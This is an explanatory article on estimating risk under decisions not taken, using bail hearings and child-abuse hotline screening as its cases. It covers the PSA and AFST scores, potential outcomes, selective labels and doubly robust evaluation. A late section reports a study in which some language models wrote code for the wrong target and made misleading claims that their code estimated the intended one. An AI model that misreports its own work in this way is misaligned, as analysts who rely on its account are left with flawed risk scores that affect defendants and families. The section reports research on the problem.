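# Predicting outcomes under decisions not taken: bail release and child-abuse hotline screening

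## The bail hearing, the child-abuse hotline and the scores used in them

Counterfactual risk prediction means estimating what will happen to a person if an official makes a particular decision, using past cases in which officials sometimes made a different one. Judges who set bail need to estimate whether a defendant, if released, will miss court or be arrested again. Child-abuse hotline workers need to estimate what will happen to a child if nobody investigates. In both settings, some officials now consult scores that statistical models compute from administrative records. For each past case, the records show only what happened after the decision the official made, so the outcome of the alternative is unknown.

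### The bail decision

Police in the United States make over ten million arrests a year, according to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). After booking, police ordinarily take the suspect to jail, and the first chance of release comes at a hearing before a judge or magistrate. Courts call this hearing the first appearance, the initial appearance or the arraignment. It usually takes place within 24 hours of arrest, except on weekends, according to the legal text *Pretrial Release and Pretrial Detention*. The limit varies by state. California Courts training material gives 48 hours, not counting Sundays and holidays, and The Bail Project's *Why People Sit in Jail for Days Before Their First Bail Hearing* describes longer waits elsewhere.

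Some people never reach a bail hearing. New York police send many home with a ticket that gives a court date. Some jurisdictions leave the release decision to a bond commissioner or use a bail schedule, which R Street Institute's *Everything You Need to Know about Bail and Pretrial Release* describes as a list of standard amounts for particular charges. A person who can pay the listed amount leaves without seeing a judge.

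At the hearing, a judge can release the defendant on recognizance, which means on a promise to return. An unsecured bond is slightly stricter, because the defendant pays nothing now but owes a stated sum if they miss a court date. Either form of release may carry conditions such as electronic monitoring. If the judge sets cash bail, the defendant must put down money or property to go free, either the full amount or a share such as 10%. In many places, a bail bondsman will post the bail for a fee. The judge can also remand the defendant, which means detaining them without the option of paying for release.

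A defendant given cash bail goes home only if the bail is paid, so researchers have to choose what counts as intervention. Kleinberg and colleagues, who studied New York City, treat setting and paying bail as one compound decision to release or not. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, study Utah cases and go by the judge's order, so cash bail counts as an intervention whether or not the defendant pays. They also warn that a defendant may stay in jail despite an order for release, either for having broken the terms of release on earlier charges or because immigration officers want to begin deportation.

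At a bail hearing, the judge must predict what the defendant would do if released, not decide guilt or punishment. In most jurisdictions, the judge considers both failure to appear in court and new crime. Alabama's rules, for example, make court appearance the primary purpose of bail and add the safety of other people and of the public, according to R Street Institute's *Navigating Bail Reform in America*. New York is one of a handful of exceptions. From 2008 to 2013, the period Kleinberg and colleagues studied, state law required judges to consider only flight risk, the risk that the defendant would not come back to court. The legislature has since rewritten the bail law several times, but according to Vital City's *'A Confusing Mess'*, New York judges are still not allowed to consider community safety when they set bail.

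Judges see the current charges and the defendant's criminal record. In some places, a pretrial agency also interviews defendants about their work and living arrangements. The judge usually sees how the defendant behaves and what they are wearing, typically the clothes they were arrested in, but the court's database doesn't record these observations. In Utah, however, judges make the first decision from a file, without a live hearing or argument from lawyers. The file contains the charges and a sworn statement of a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and the judge may also search online for the defendant's criminal history.

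### Hotline screening

Child protection agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in the 2024 federal fiscal year, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the government's annual figures. A referral is a call or message that alleges abuse or neglect, and it may concern several children. The Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* counted about 7.8 million children in 4.4 million referrals the year before. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports that three quarters of referrals in the Colorado county it studied came from mandated reporters, who are teachers, police officers, medical staff and others required by law to report a suspicion.

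The agency then decides whether to screen the referral in and open an investigation, or screen it out and close it. Some states also offer an "alternative response", an assessment that ends without a finding on whether abuse took place. Federal figures include these referrals among those screened in. Agencies screen out calls that don't allege anything the law treats as maltreatment, that contain too little information to act on, or that belong with another agency. Nationally, they screened in 47.1% of referrals in 2024, down from 57.6% in 2017.

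Grimon and Mills report that workers have minutes to make each decision and little information beyond the caller's account and the family's history with the agency. Who makes the decision varies by place. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a call screener gathers the facts and consults a supervisor. The office makes more than 80 such decisions a day. Colorado requires a group process for most referrals. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes teams of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers who meet each morning to review the previous day's referrals and reach a consensus on each.

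Pennsylvania law divides referrals into two categories, and the county must investigate every referral in the one called child protective services, according to a summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Workers have discretion only over general protective services referrals, which include calls about a risk of harm. Most referrals are in this second category. In 2024 there were 176,496 of them across the state, compared with 41,070 child protective services referrals.

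An investigator visits the home and speaks with the alleged victims, the alleged perpetrators and the person who called. The investigator then decides whether the evidence supports the allegation and whether to recommend services, which may be voluntary or compulsory. In extreme cases the child goes into foster care, which researchers call placement. A family whose referral the agency screens out may be offered light support, but often it never learns that anyone called. Several of these researchers cite an estimate that 37% of American children go through an investigation before they turn 18.

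### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures), a philanthropy, funded its development. According to the foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers analysed 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions and picked the nine facts that best predicted how a defendant would behave if released before trial.

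APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the official guide, lists the nine:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest
- any earlier misdemeanour conviction
- any earlier felony conviction
- any earlier conviction for violence
- missed court dates in the past two years
- missed court dates before that
- any earlier sentence to incarceration

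Different subsets of these facts are used to calculate three scores. The first predicts failure to appear, which means missing a pretrial hearing so that the court issues a warrant or something similar. The second predicts any new arrest during pretrial release, and the third predicts a new arrest for a violent offence during that period.

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, but the rules for users forbid this to avoid mistakes. In an invented example, police arrest Daniel, a 22-year-old, for shoplifting. He already has a charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, he missed one court date last year, and he has never served a sentence. The points below come from *PSA Scoring Grids*, a sheet from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The sheet counts only the two more serious classes of misdemeanour, and Daniel's conviction was for one of them.

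| Fact on Daniel's file | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 23 at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |

A conversion table turns the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. The total for violence becomes a flag, either present or absent. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits users from merging the three results into one number and requires every report to a judge to show the person's value on all nine facts.

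The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own table, called a release conditions matrix or decision-making framework, that matches combinations of scores to recommendations. In Fresno County's leaflet *Public Safety Assessment*, the recommendation for a person with a 1 for failure to appear and a 2 for new arrest is release on recognizance, while for someone with a 5 and a 6 it is release with pretrial services. The judge receives a printout or computer file with the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation, and is free to decide otherwise.

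### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool and its Colorado relatives

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) grew out of an unusual database that links Allegheny County's child welfare files with records of public benefits, jail, juvenile probation, and mental health and drug treatment. Hotline staff could already look up these records, but reading the history of every adult and child involved in a call might take hours, and nothing ensured that two workers would give the same fact the same weight. In 2014 the county asked for proposals to make better use of the data, and a group of university researchers won the contract. The county began using their tool in August 2016.

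In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) describe how they built and checked the hotline score. They began with 76,964 records from April 2010 to July 2014, one for each child on each referral, with about 800 variables each. They kept the 46,503 records of children whose referrals the county had screened in, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a weighted sum of facts into a probability, on 71 selected variables. The model estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years if the county investigates.

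The model's developers chose foster-care placement as the outcome because it is a recorded event that stands in reasonably well for severe maltreatment, and because hotline staff do not decide it. Staff who see a high score therefore cannot directly bring about the outcome it predicts. The county withholds the score from investigators for the same reason. The first version also had a second model, which estimated the chance of a re-referral, a later hotline report about the same child, if the county screened the call out. County leaders never favored this model. People call again for many reasons that do not warrant an investigation, and after reviewing how the model ranked cases, the county judged re-referral a poor guide to which cases warranted one.

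Workers see a score from 1 to 20 instead of the probability. The score ranks cases by estimated risk, with a twentieth of the cases at each score. The range of risk within a score varies, so two children who both score 19 may differ more in risk than a child who scores 6 and a child who scores 10. At launch, the county labelled scores of 18 and above "mandatory screen-ins", although a supervisor could overrule the label. The current rules set defaults, according to a review of research on the tool by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software shows the words "high-risk protocol" with no number and preselects screening in. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it shows "low-risk protocol" and preselects screening out. Supervisors regularly override both defaults.

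The first test overstated the model's accuracy for two reasons, which the researchers discovered only after launch. First, they had split the records at random into one part for fitting the model and another for testing it, which put some children in both parts and separated some siblings from the same call. Siblings often go into care together, so the fitting data in effect contained some of the test answers. Second, the researchers had chosen the 71 variables using all the data, including the test records.

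For the corrected test, the researchers kept all records of the same child or referral together, in either the fitting data or the test data, and rebuilt a copy of the AFST from the fitting data alone. On the 14,417 test records, the copy had an AUC of 0.74. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random child who later entered care above a random child who did not; random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The highest-scoring quarter of cases contained 54% of the children who later entered care and 20% of those who did not. More flexible methods did better, with the best reaching an AUC of 0.80. The copy's scores were less consistent across racial groups at the top of the scale, where about 50% of Black children and 30% of White children with a score of 20 later entered care.

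All of these figures describe children whom the county investigated. Hotline workers need a score for every child on a call, including those whose referrals they will close. Chouldechova and colleagues could only partly check the model on children whose referrals were closed, using those whom the county first screened out and then screened in after another call soon afterwards. The model still performed well on these children in a preliminary analysis, but the researchers say this is not enough to show that it performs well on all referrals.

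In the study's sample of 11,157 referrals screened after launch, supervisors overruled nearly one in four of the mandatory screen-ins. Decisions followed the workers' own ratings of risk and safety much more closely than the score. Workers had some reason for this, because the AFST does not use the allegation itself. It can pick up a long history of trouble but miss the emergency that the caller has just described.

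Many of the same researchers later built similar tools in Colorado. Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, began using one in February 2019. Its score also runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years of the referral. Because the state's computers match records overnight, the score arrives a day late and can't be used for urgent responses. For four weeks, the county tried showing teams the score both before and after they reached a decision, and it then chose to show it afterwards.

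Grimon and Mills studied another version in one of Colorado's largest counties. Its developers fitted the model to about 500,000 child records from across the state and left out race, ethnicity and disability. The team hears the allegation read aloud and then opens the score, with the highest in the household displayed most prominently. The screen also shows the corresponding probability, which rises steeply from under 0.5% for a score of 1 to 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20.

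### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe the gap in the records in terms of potential outcomes, meaning what would happen under each decision the judge could make. Suppose Daniel will forget his court date if the judge releases him, and guards will bring him to court if the judge holds him until trial. Both statements can be true before the judge rules, but the records will show only one of these outcomes. If the judge sets cash bail and a relative pays it, Daniel may still forget the date, so intervention does not always change the result.

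Suppose a teacher calls the hotline because Ellie, an invented six-year-old, comes to school hungry. If the agency investigates, it will discover that her father's drug use is worse than the teacher knew, and a judge will order her into foster care. If the agency screens the call out, her grandmother will move in, nobody will call again and Ellie will stay at home. Investigation therefore causes the foster placement, but it might also prevent an injury, so a potential outcome means little unless the event is specified.

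D is the decision and Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 if the bad event happens and Y = 0 if it does not. The number in brackets after Y is the decision under which the outcome would occur.

| Symbol | Bail | Hotline |
|---|---|---|
| D = 0, the baseline decision | Release | Screen out |
| D = 1, intervention | Detention or cash bail | Screen in and investigate |
| Y(0) | What happens if the judge releases the defendant | What happens if the agency closes the referral |
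| Y(1) | What happens if the judge detains the defendant or sets cash bail | What happens if the agency investigates |
| X, the recorded facts | Age, charges, criminal record | Family's history in county or state records |

For Daniel, with failure to appear as the outcome and detention as the intervention, Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0. For Ellie, with placement as the outcome, Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1. Nobody knows both values for a real person, so a score can only be a probability for people with the same recorded facts. The baseline risk is the probability that Y(0) = 1, given X.

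The PSA's target is baseline risk, because its three outcomes are things people do while on release. The AFST's target is the other potential outcome. It estimates the probability that Y(1) = 1, which is the chance of placement if the county investigates. Allegheny County discarded its re-referral model, the one that dealt with children whose calls the agency closes.

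## How risk under one decision differs from the risk seen in past records

A score built from past records can estimate three quantities, which may rank the same people differently. Statisticians write all three with the letter E, for expected value. Y is 1 if the bad event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is the probability of that event. The vertical bar means "given", so E[Y | X] is that probability for people with the recorded facts X.

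- Recorded risk, E[Y | X], is how often the bad event happened to such people under whatever decisions officials made at the time.
- Baseline risk, E[Y(0) | X], is how often it would happen if officials intervened for none of them.
- The effect of intervening, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], is how far intervention would raise or lower that rate. A negative number means that it prevents bad events.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, compare these targets and find that developers most often choose recorded risk. These developers pool all past cases and fit a model that predicts Y from X, without including the decision D.

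Recorded risk is a weighted average of what happened after each decision:

E[Y | X] = P(D=0 | X) · E[Y | X, D=0] + P(D=1 | X) · E[Y | X, D=1]

The weights are the share of cases in which officials intervened and the share in which they did not. Recorded risk can therefore change when officials intervene more or less often, even if the people they deal with stay the same.

### A hotline example

Suppose a county's hotline receives calls about two types of family, A and B, which the recorded facts distinguish. The outcome is re-referral within six months. Investigation leads to services that greatly help type A families but make no difference to type B families. Hotline workers have learned to recognise type A families and investigate nearly all calls about them.

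| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Re-referral rate if screened out | 60% | 20% |
| Re-referral rate if investigated | 10% | 20% |
| Share the county investigates | 90% | 10% |
| Recorded risk | 15% | 20% |
| Effect of investigating | −50 points | 0 |

Out of 100 type A families, the county investigates 90, and 9 of those have another report. It screens out the other 10, and 6 of those have another report, which makes 15 in all. A model that fitted the records perfectly would give type A a risk of 15% and type B a risk of 20%. This ranking is the wrong way round for deciding which calls are safe to close. If the county trusted it and stopped investigating type A, the number of those 100 families with another report would rise from 15 to 60. Investigating more type B families would not offset any of that increase.

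Testing the model on past cases left out of its training would not reveal the mistake. The recorded-risk model would look perfect on that test, while a model that correctly gave type A a baseline risk of 60% would seem to overstate the risk fourfold.

The 15% is also specific to this county. If a neighbouring county had identical families but investigated only half of type A, it would record a re-referral rate of 35%. Liu and colleagues warn that recorded-risk models are fragile for this reason when a programme ends or expands, or when one jurisdiction adopts a tool built in another. They also cite Koepke and Robinson's argument that data from before a bail reform can produce "zombie predictions", which overestimate risk because the reform has since reduced it.

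Something like the reversal of A and B appears in real hotline data. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) used more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County hotline to build two models of re-referral within six months. They fitted one to all the calls, which gives recorded risk, and the other only to calls the county had screened out, which is meant to give baseline risk. They then compared the scores of four groups of children: those whose calls the county had screened out, those whose calls it had investigated, those whose families it had offered services, and those it had placed in foster care.

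If social workers judge danger well, risk should rise from the screened-out group to the placed group. The baseline-risk model's scores followed that order, but the recorded-risk model rated more cases as high-risk among the screened-out calls than in any other group. The county was investigating about half of all calls. Had it used the recorded-risk model to choose that half, it would have screened out nearly 50% of the children whom workers went on to place in care. The baseline-risk model would have selected 73% of them for investigation. This comparison takes the workers' judgment as the standard, so it cannot show whether either model correctly predicts what would have happened without an investigation. Coston and colleagues also developed a statistical test of that, called a doubly robust evaluation, and the baseline-risk model did better on it too.

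### A bail example

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases 60 of them, and 6 of those (10%) miss a court date. The judge detains the other 40, of whom 16 (40%) would have missed a date if released. The baseline risk for people with this file is therefore 22%, but no one can learn the figure of 16 from the court's database.

The risk seen in past records differs from the risk under release because the judge knew something that is missing from the file. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo. Suppose that among young defendants the tattoo is a strong sign of risk, and that judges see it and never release anyone who has one. The database contains ages but not tattoos. An analyst who predicted the behaviour of all young defendants from those whom judges released would be using only those without tattoos, and would underestimate the risk.

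An analyst could leave out the 40 detained defendants, which gives a risk of 10%, or count them as people who did not miss court, which gives the recorded risk defined above, 6%. Counting them this way is literally accurate, because guards brought them to their hearings. If a court relied on the 10% figure and released all 100 defendants, it would expect 10 missed court dates and get 22.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In machine learning, a label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and here the decision-maker's choices determine which cases have one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses bail as an example, points out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. This makes a model hard to test as well as to build. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the difficulty as evaluating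 a new system with data collected under the system it is supposed to improve. In the New York City data that Kleinberg and colleagues used, about 26% of defendants stayed in jail, so nobody knows whether they would have come to court if released.

The errors in the two examples have different causes. In the hotline example, investigation changed the outcome, and the analyst can correct for this by excluding the families that the county investigated. Six of the ten remaining type A families had another report, which gives the correct risk of 60%. In the bail example, excluding the detained defendants still gives the wrong answer of 10%, because the judge chose whom to detain using facts that the analyst doesn't have. Both errors can occur at a real hotline, since workers hear the caller's voice and may act on details that nobody enters into the system.

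### Which outcomes the records contain

The outcomes that researchers use for bail and for the hotline are missing from the records in different ways.

| Outcome | After the baseline decision | After intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | Seen | Not possible in jail; seen if the defendant pays cash bail and goes home |
| Re-referral to the hotline | Seen | Seen, but the investigation may have changed it |
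| Placement in foster care | Not seen | Seen |

In both settings, an official wants to know what will happen if nobody intervenes, but past officials intervened more often where they expected trouble. Ordinary predictions from the records will therefore tend to understate the risk of not intervening in the cases that worried those officials most, at least where they were right to worry and their intervention worked.

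Jail leaves an obvious gap in the bail data, but the re-referral data has a yes or no outcome for every child, so nothing appears to be missing. An analyst can fit a model to all the rows and get a respectable accuracy figure without ever thinking about the screening decision. The effect of that decision is also harder to predict. Everyone knows that jail prevents missed court dates, but nobody knows in advance what an investigation will do for a particular family.

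Placement outside the home appears in the records only after the county intervenes, unlike a missed court date, which can happen only if the defendant is released. Coston and colleagues conclude that placement can't be used to estimate a child's risk if the county doesn't investigate, and they chose re-referral instead. The AFST's developers used placement data on investigated children, but no amount of that data will show what happens to children whose calls the county closes. A child whose call is closed can still be placed later if someone calls again and the county investigates, but that outcome depends on two screening decisions.

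The records are better suited to estimating re-referral, but Allegheny County rejected that outcome as a poor guide to which calls warrant an investigation. Correcting for past decisions improves the estimate of how often people will call again, but it doesn't make repeat calls a better measure of actual maltreatment.

### Whether bail is a pure prediction problem

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges deciding on bail need a prediction, not an estimate of cause and effect. They contrast bail with college scholarships, where a government that wants to widen eligibility has to find out what difference the scholarship makes. For bail, they write, "The causal effect of jail on flight risk, though, is known." The judge doesn't know how likely the defendant is to miss court if released.

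The notation makes the argument precise. If D=1 means jail until trial and the outcome is a missed court date, then Y(1) = 0 for everybody, and so

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] = −E[Y(0) | X]

If a defendant's baseline risk of missing a court date is 22%, jail lowers that risk by 22 points, to zero. The higher the baseline risk, the more jail reduces it, so a judge who knows a defendant's baseline risk also knows the effect of jail.

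Researchers use "pure prediction" in different senses. Coston and colleagues reserve it for settings in which the decision has no influence on the outcome, so that recorded risk and baseline risk are equal. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so the person needs only a forecast. Bail doesn't meet this definition, because jail prevents missed court dates. It does meet a looser definition that Liu and colleagues also describe, in which the action works for everyone regardless of their circumstances. Their example is a cash payment to people at risk of homelessness, if the payment is so effective that differences between recipients hardly matter.

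Kleinberg and colleagues' argument is sound for jail and missed court dates, but it establishes only which quantity to estimate. An analyst still has to estimate the baseline risk of the 40 detained defendants without seeing their outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues recognise this and call the selective labels problem in bail one-sided. Researchers can work out what would have happened if judges had jailed more of the people they released, because those people would have missed no court dates, but they can't do the same for releasing people whom judges jailed.

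The argument also covers only the period before trial. Liu and colleagues raise the concern that contact with the criminal justice system can lead to more crime, and Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that time in jail reduces later employment and raises the chance of conviction. To account for these harms, a judge would have to know how they vary from person to person.

Cash bail is harder to handle because it has no single known effect. *Psychological AI* notes that it often means jail for defendants too poor to pay. Defendants who can pay go home, but lose the money if they don't return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues say judges avoid setting trivial amounts even for low-risk defendants, because a substantial sum gives them a reason to come back. If cash bail counts as intervention, Y(1) is 0 for those who can't pay and uncertain for those who can.

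Suppose two groups of defendants both have a 30% baseline risk of missing court, and that anyone who pays bail has a 20% risk. Those who can't pay stay in jail, so they don't miss court. If half of the first group can pay, cash bail lowers that group's rate of missed dates by 20 points, to 10%. If 90% of the second group can pay, its rate falls by only 12 points, to 18%. Bail therefore has a larger effect on the group with less money, even though both groups have the same baseline risk.

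Kleinberg and colleagues count paid bail as release, which shifts the problem to the outcomes recorded under release. Those outcomes include those of people who had money at stake, so they do not show how defendants behave when a judge releases them without bail. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge that assigning a jailed defendant the failure rate of similar people who got out therefore assumes that some bail amount would produce that rate in the jailed defendant too.

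Misjudging who can afford bail does not explain why judges release very risky defendants, because judges also release such defendants without bail. Among defendants released without bail, 59.2% of the 1% with the highest predicted risk missed court, compared with 56.3% of the riskiest 1% of all released defendants. This comparison doesn't measure how much the threat of losing money changes behaviour.

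Nobody has proposed a comparable shortcut for the hotline. An investigation may lead to help, to removal of the child or to nothing, and its effect could vary as much as it does between families A and B. Whether officials should give priority to families with a high baseline risk or to those for whom an investigation would have a large effect is partly a question of values.

### The assumptions that connect records to baseline risk

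Analysts can estimate baseline risk from past records if three assumptions hold.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the decision that the official actually made:

Y = D · Y(1) + (1 − D) · Y(0)

For a released defendant, Y is Y(0), and for an investigated family, Y is Y(1). This assumes, among other things, that a decision about one person doesn't alter another person's outcome. Coston and colleagues consider that reasonable for the hotline, since investigating one family is unlikely to affect another, and they give all the children in a family the same decision. The assumption is less safe for crime committed by defendants on bail. Kleinberg and colleagues raise the possibility that if several people commit crimes together and a judge jails one of them, someone else may take that person's place. They raise it for new arrests but not for missed court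 dates. Consistency also requires the baseline decision to mean roughly the same thing in every case, which is doubtful if "release" covers both release on a simple promise to return and release with a large sum held by the court.

Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same recorded facts, the decision had no connection with what would happen under the baseline decision. This is written Y(0) ⟂ D | X, where ⟂ means "is statistically independent of". A lottery among people with identical files would guarantee it. Liu and colleagues note that a judge's impression of a defendant's manner could violate it if the impression affects the decision, is related to the defendant's later behaviour and is not recorded. No one can check this assumption from the records because the check would require the missing outcomes.

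Coston and colleagues think that unconfoundedness may be reasonable for their hotline data, which contain most of the information that call screeners use. They had more than 1,000 facts about each call, including the type of allegation and the workers' own ratings of risk and danger, which record some of the workers' impressions. The assumption would be harder to defend for a dataset without these ratings, or one limited to a defendant's age and criminal record.

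Overlap means that people of every recorded type had some chance of receiving the baseline decision, or P(D=0 | X) > 0. Pennsylvania law violates this assumption for a category of referrals by requiring counties to investigate all of them. Coston and colleagues suggest removing cases in which the decision was nearly certain, since a worker who already knows what to do doesn't need a score. That is fair if the score is meant to help with difficult decisions, but less convincing if the county wants to find out whether its routine investigations are necessary, because records of families it always investigates don't show what happens without an investigation.

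A lack of overlap can prevent accurate predictions even when an analyst knows everything the judge knew. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail under selective labels, even when the data leave out nothing relevant. For example, judges may detain every defendant with a particular kind of record. Giving extra weight to the most similar released defendants doesn't help if none is similar enough.

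When all three assumptions hold, two steps lead from baseline risk to something an analyst can calculate:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, D=0] = E[Y | X, D=0]

Unconfoundedness justifies the first step. If the decision is unrelated to Y(0) among people with the same file, those who received the baseline decision have the same average Y(0) as everyone else with that file. Consistency justifies the second step, because the recorded outcome of a person who received the baseline decision is Y(0). Overlap ensures that some people with each file received the baseline decision. In practice, the analyst fits a model only to released defendants or screened-out calls, then applies it to all defendants or calls.

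For type A families, this gives the correct 60%. In the bail example it gives 10%, because the first step fails. Without unconfoundedness, the correct expression has two parts:

E[Y(0) | X] = P(D=0 | X) · E[Y(0) | X, D=0] + P(D=1 | X) · E[Y(0) | X, D=1]

With the numbers from the example, this is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%. The database supplies every figure except the 40%.

Likewise, if the assumptions hold with the decisions swapped, then E[Y(1) | X] = E[Y | X, D=1]. The AFST's developers rely on this equation when they apply a model fitted to investigated children to every child on a call.

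### Language models that write prediction code

Analysts now often ask language models to write the code for a risk model, and the language model may choose the target. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether it chooses well. The paper cites an experiment at Anthropic in which expert analysts followed their AI agents' randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices, such as which outcome measure or comparison method to use. Analysts could therefore easily leave a poor choice of target in place.

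Zhang and Coston gave the same kind of task to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. In the child-welfare task, each model received a description of hotline records and ten sample rows, and was asked to write Python code to predict re-referral and "inform future screening decisions". The description mentioned that families whose calls the county screened in were referred for services. Other tasks asked for predictions of medical costs, where some patients had been enrolled in a care programme, and of earnings, where some jobseekers had received training. In every task, the code was meant to predict the expected outcome without intervention.

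The researchers invented the child-welfare records but modelled them on Allegheny County's. In the real data, the recorded re-referral rate averaged 25%. The estimated average was 30% if the county screened out every call and 20% if it investigated every call. For the invented records, the researchers kept the 30% rate but made investigation more effective by lowering the 20% rate to 10%.

Each task came in seven versions, one with no guidance on method and six with guidance ranging from a plain description of the setting to a full specification. Each model answered each version 30 times, for a total of 9,240 responses, including those for a second set of child-welfare records. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, also one of the six earlier models tested, judge whether the code used a suitable method. They checked samples of its verdicts by hand but did not run the code. On the main sample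 for the newer models, Opus 4.8 agreed with the human verdict on the choice of target in 104 of 105 cases.

Three methods counted as correct. The code could fit a model only to cases without intervention. It could fit a model to all cases, with the decision as a predictor, and set the decision to "no intervention" when predicting. Or it could use only the cases without intervention and weight each one by 1/P(D=0 | X), so that they represented all cases. For type A families, this weighting would count each of the ten screened-out families as ten, so the six re-referrals would become 60 in 100.

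The table gives the share of child-welfare responses whose code used one of these methods.

| What the request contained | Six earlier models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0% | 23% |
| A plain description of how screening affects outcomes and how the county will use the score | 51% | 100% |
| The target in symbols and the assumption of unconfoundedness | 93% | 100% |
| The target, the assumption and the method | 99% | 100% |

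Without guidance, none of the earlier models' 169 usable responses was correct, compared with 34 of the newer models' 150. Claude Opus 5.5 produced 24 of those 34, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced none. The newer models chose a suitable method in 78% of the employment responses but only 2% of the healthcare ones. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment data helped because researchers who study cause and effect have written about them for decades, and that work may have been in the models' training data.

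The newer models seem able to recognize the problem even when they fail to solve it. In 86 of their 150 child-welfare responses without guidance, the explanation described how past decisions distort the outcomes, but the code did not correct for this. Of those 86 responses, 63 also included a warning that the code did not estimate risk without intervention. Someone who ran the code without reading the warning would still have ended up with a model of recorded risk. Responses from the earlier models more often contained false statements that the code estimated the intended target. When the request described the setting, about 8% of their responses contained misleading claims, nearly all of this kind.

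The request without guidance was also ambiguous, since a request for a model of re-referral could reasonably mean a model of recorded risk. The jump from 23% to 100% after a short description of the setting suggests that the newer models can solve the problem but often don't treat it as part of the task. Analysts who understand the issue will probably mention it in their request, so the danger is greatest for those who don't understand it.

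All three accepted methods also depend on unconfoundedness and overlap, so choosing the right method is not enough. When told to fit only to screened-out cases, the newer models named any such assumption in 36% of their child-welfare responses, and the earlier models did so in 4%. Applied to the 100 defendants with identical files, the same method would put their risk at 10% and would count as correct in this study.

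## Estimating the missing outcomes from the facts on file

Analysts rely on unconfoundedness both to build scores and to test them. To test how well a score predicts baseline risk, they have to compare the score with Y(0), which is missing for everyone on whom officials intervened.

### Three ways to test a score

To test a score, analysts often choose a cutoff and flag every case above it. Coston and colleagues define the usual measures of accuracy in terms of Y(0):

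- The true positive rate, or recall, is P(flagged | Y(0) = 1). Of the cases that would end badly without intervention, it is the share that the score flags.
- Precision is P(Y(0) = 1 | flagged). Of the flagged cases, it is the share that would end badly without intervention.
- Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. Of the cases with scores between 20% and 30%, about 25% should have Y(0) = 1.

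The simplest test uses the recorded outcome Y in place of Y(0). A second test uses only the cases that received the baseline decision, where Y equals Y(0). A third estimates Y(0) for every case.

The choice matters for the two types of family in the earlier hotline example. Suppose the county receives 100 calls about each type. A model of baseline risk would flag type A, and a model of recorded risk would flag type B. The table shows the true positive rate under each test.

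| Outcomes used in the test | Model that flags type A | Model that flags type B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes of all 200 families | 15 of 35 (43%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Outcomes of screened-out families only | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Y(0) for all 200 families | 60 of 80 (75%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |

The wrong model looks better on both of the simpler tests. The second test uses only genuine Y(0) outcomes, but it still ranks the models wrongly because it includes only 10 type A families and 90 of type B. In this example, the second test does give the correct precision for each model, 60% for the first model and 20% for the second model.

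In real data, the second test could err in either direction. Coston and colleagues point out that hotline workers are more likely to screen in a call if the alleged perpetrator has a history of abuse. The county also has more information about such families, so a model may rank them more accurately than it ranks screened-out families.

### The doubly robust estimate

The third test needs two models. The outcome model, m(X), estimates baseline risk from the recorded facts. The propensity model, π(X), estimates the probability of intervention, P(D=1 | X). The analyst combines them to calculate a value for each case:

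φ = m(X) + [(1 − D) / (1 − π(X))] · (Y − m(X))

The average of φ over all cases is the doubly robust estimate of average baseline risk. If officials intervened in a case, D = 1 and the second term is zero, so φ is just the outcome model's prediction. If they did not, the second term adds the error in that prediction, divided by 1 − π(X). The division gives the error more weight so that it also represents similar cases in which officials intervened.

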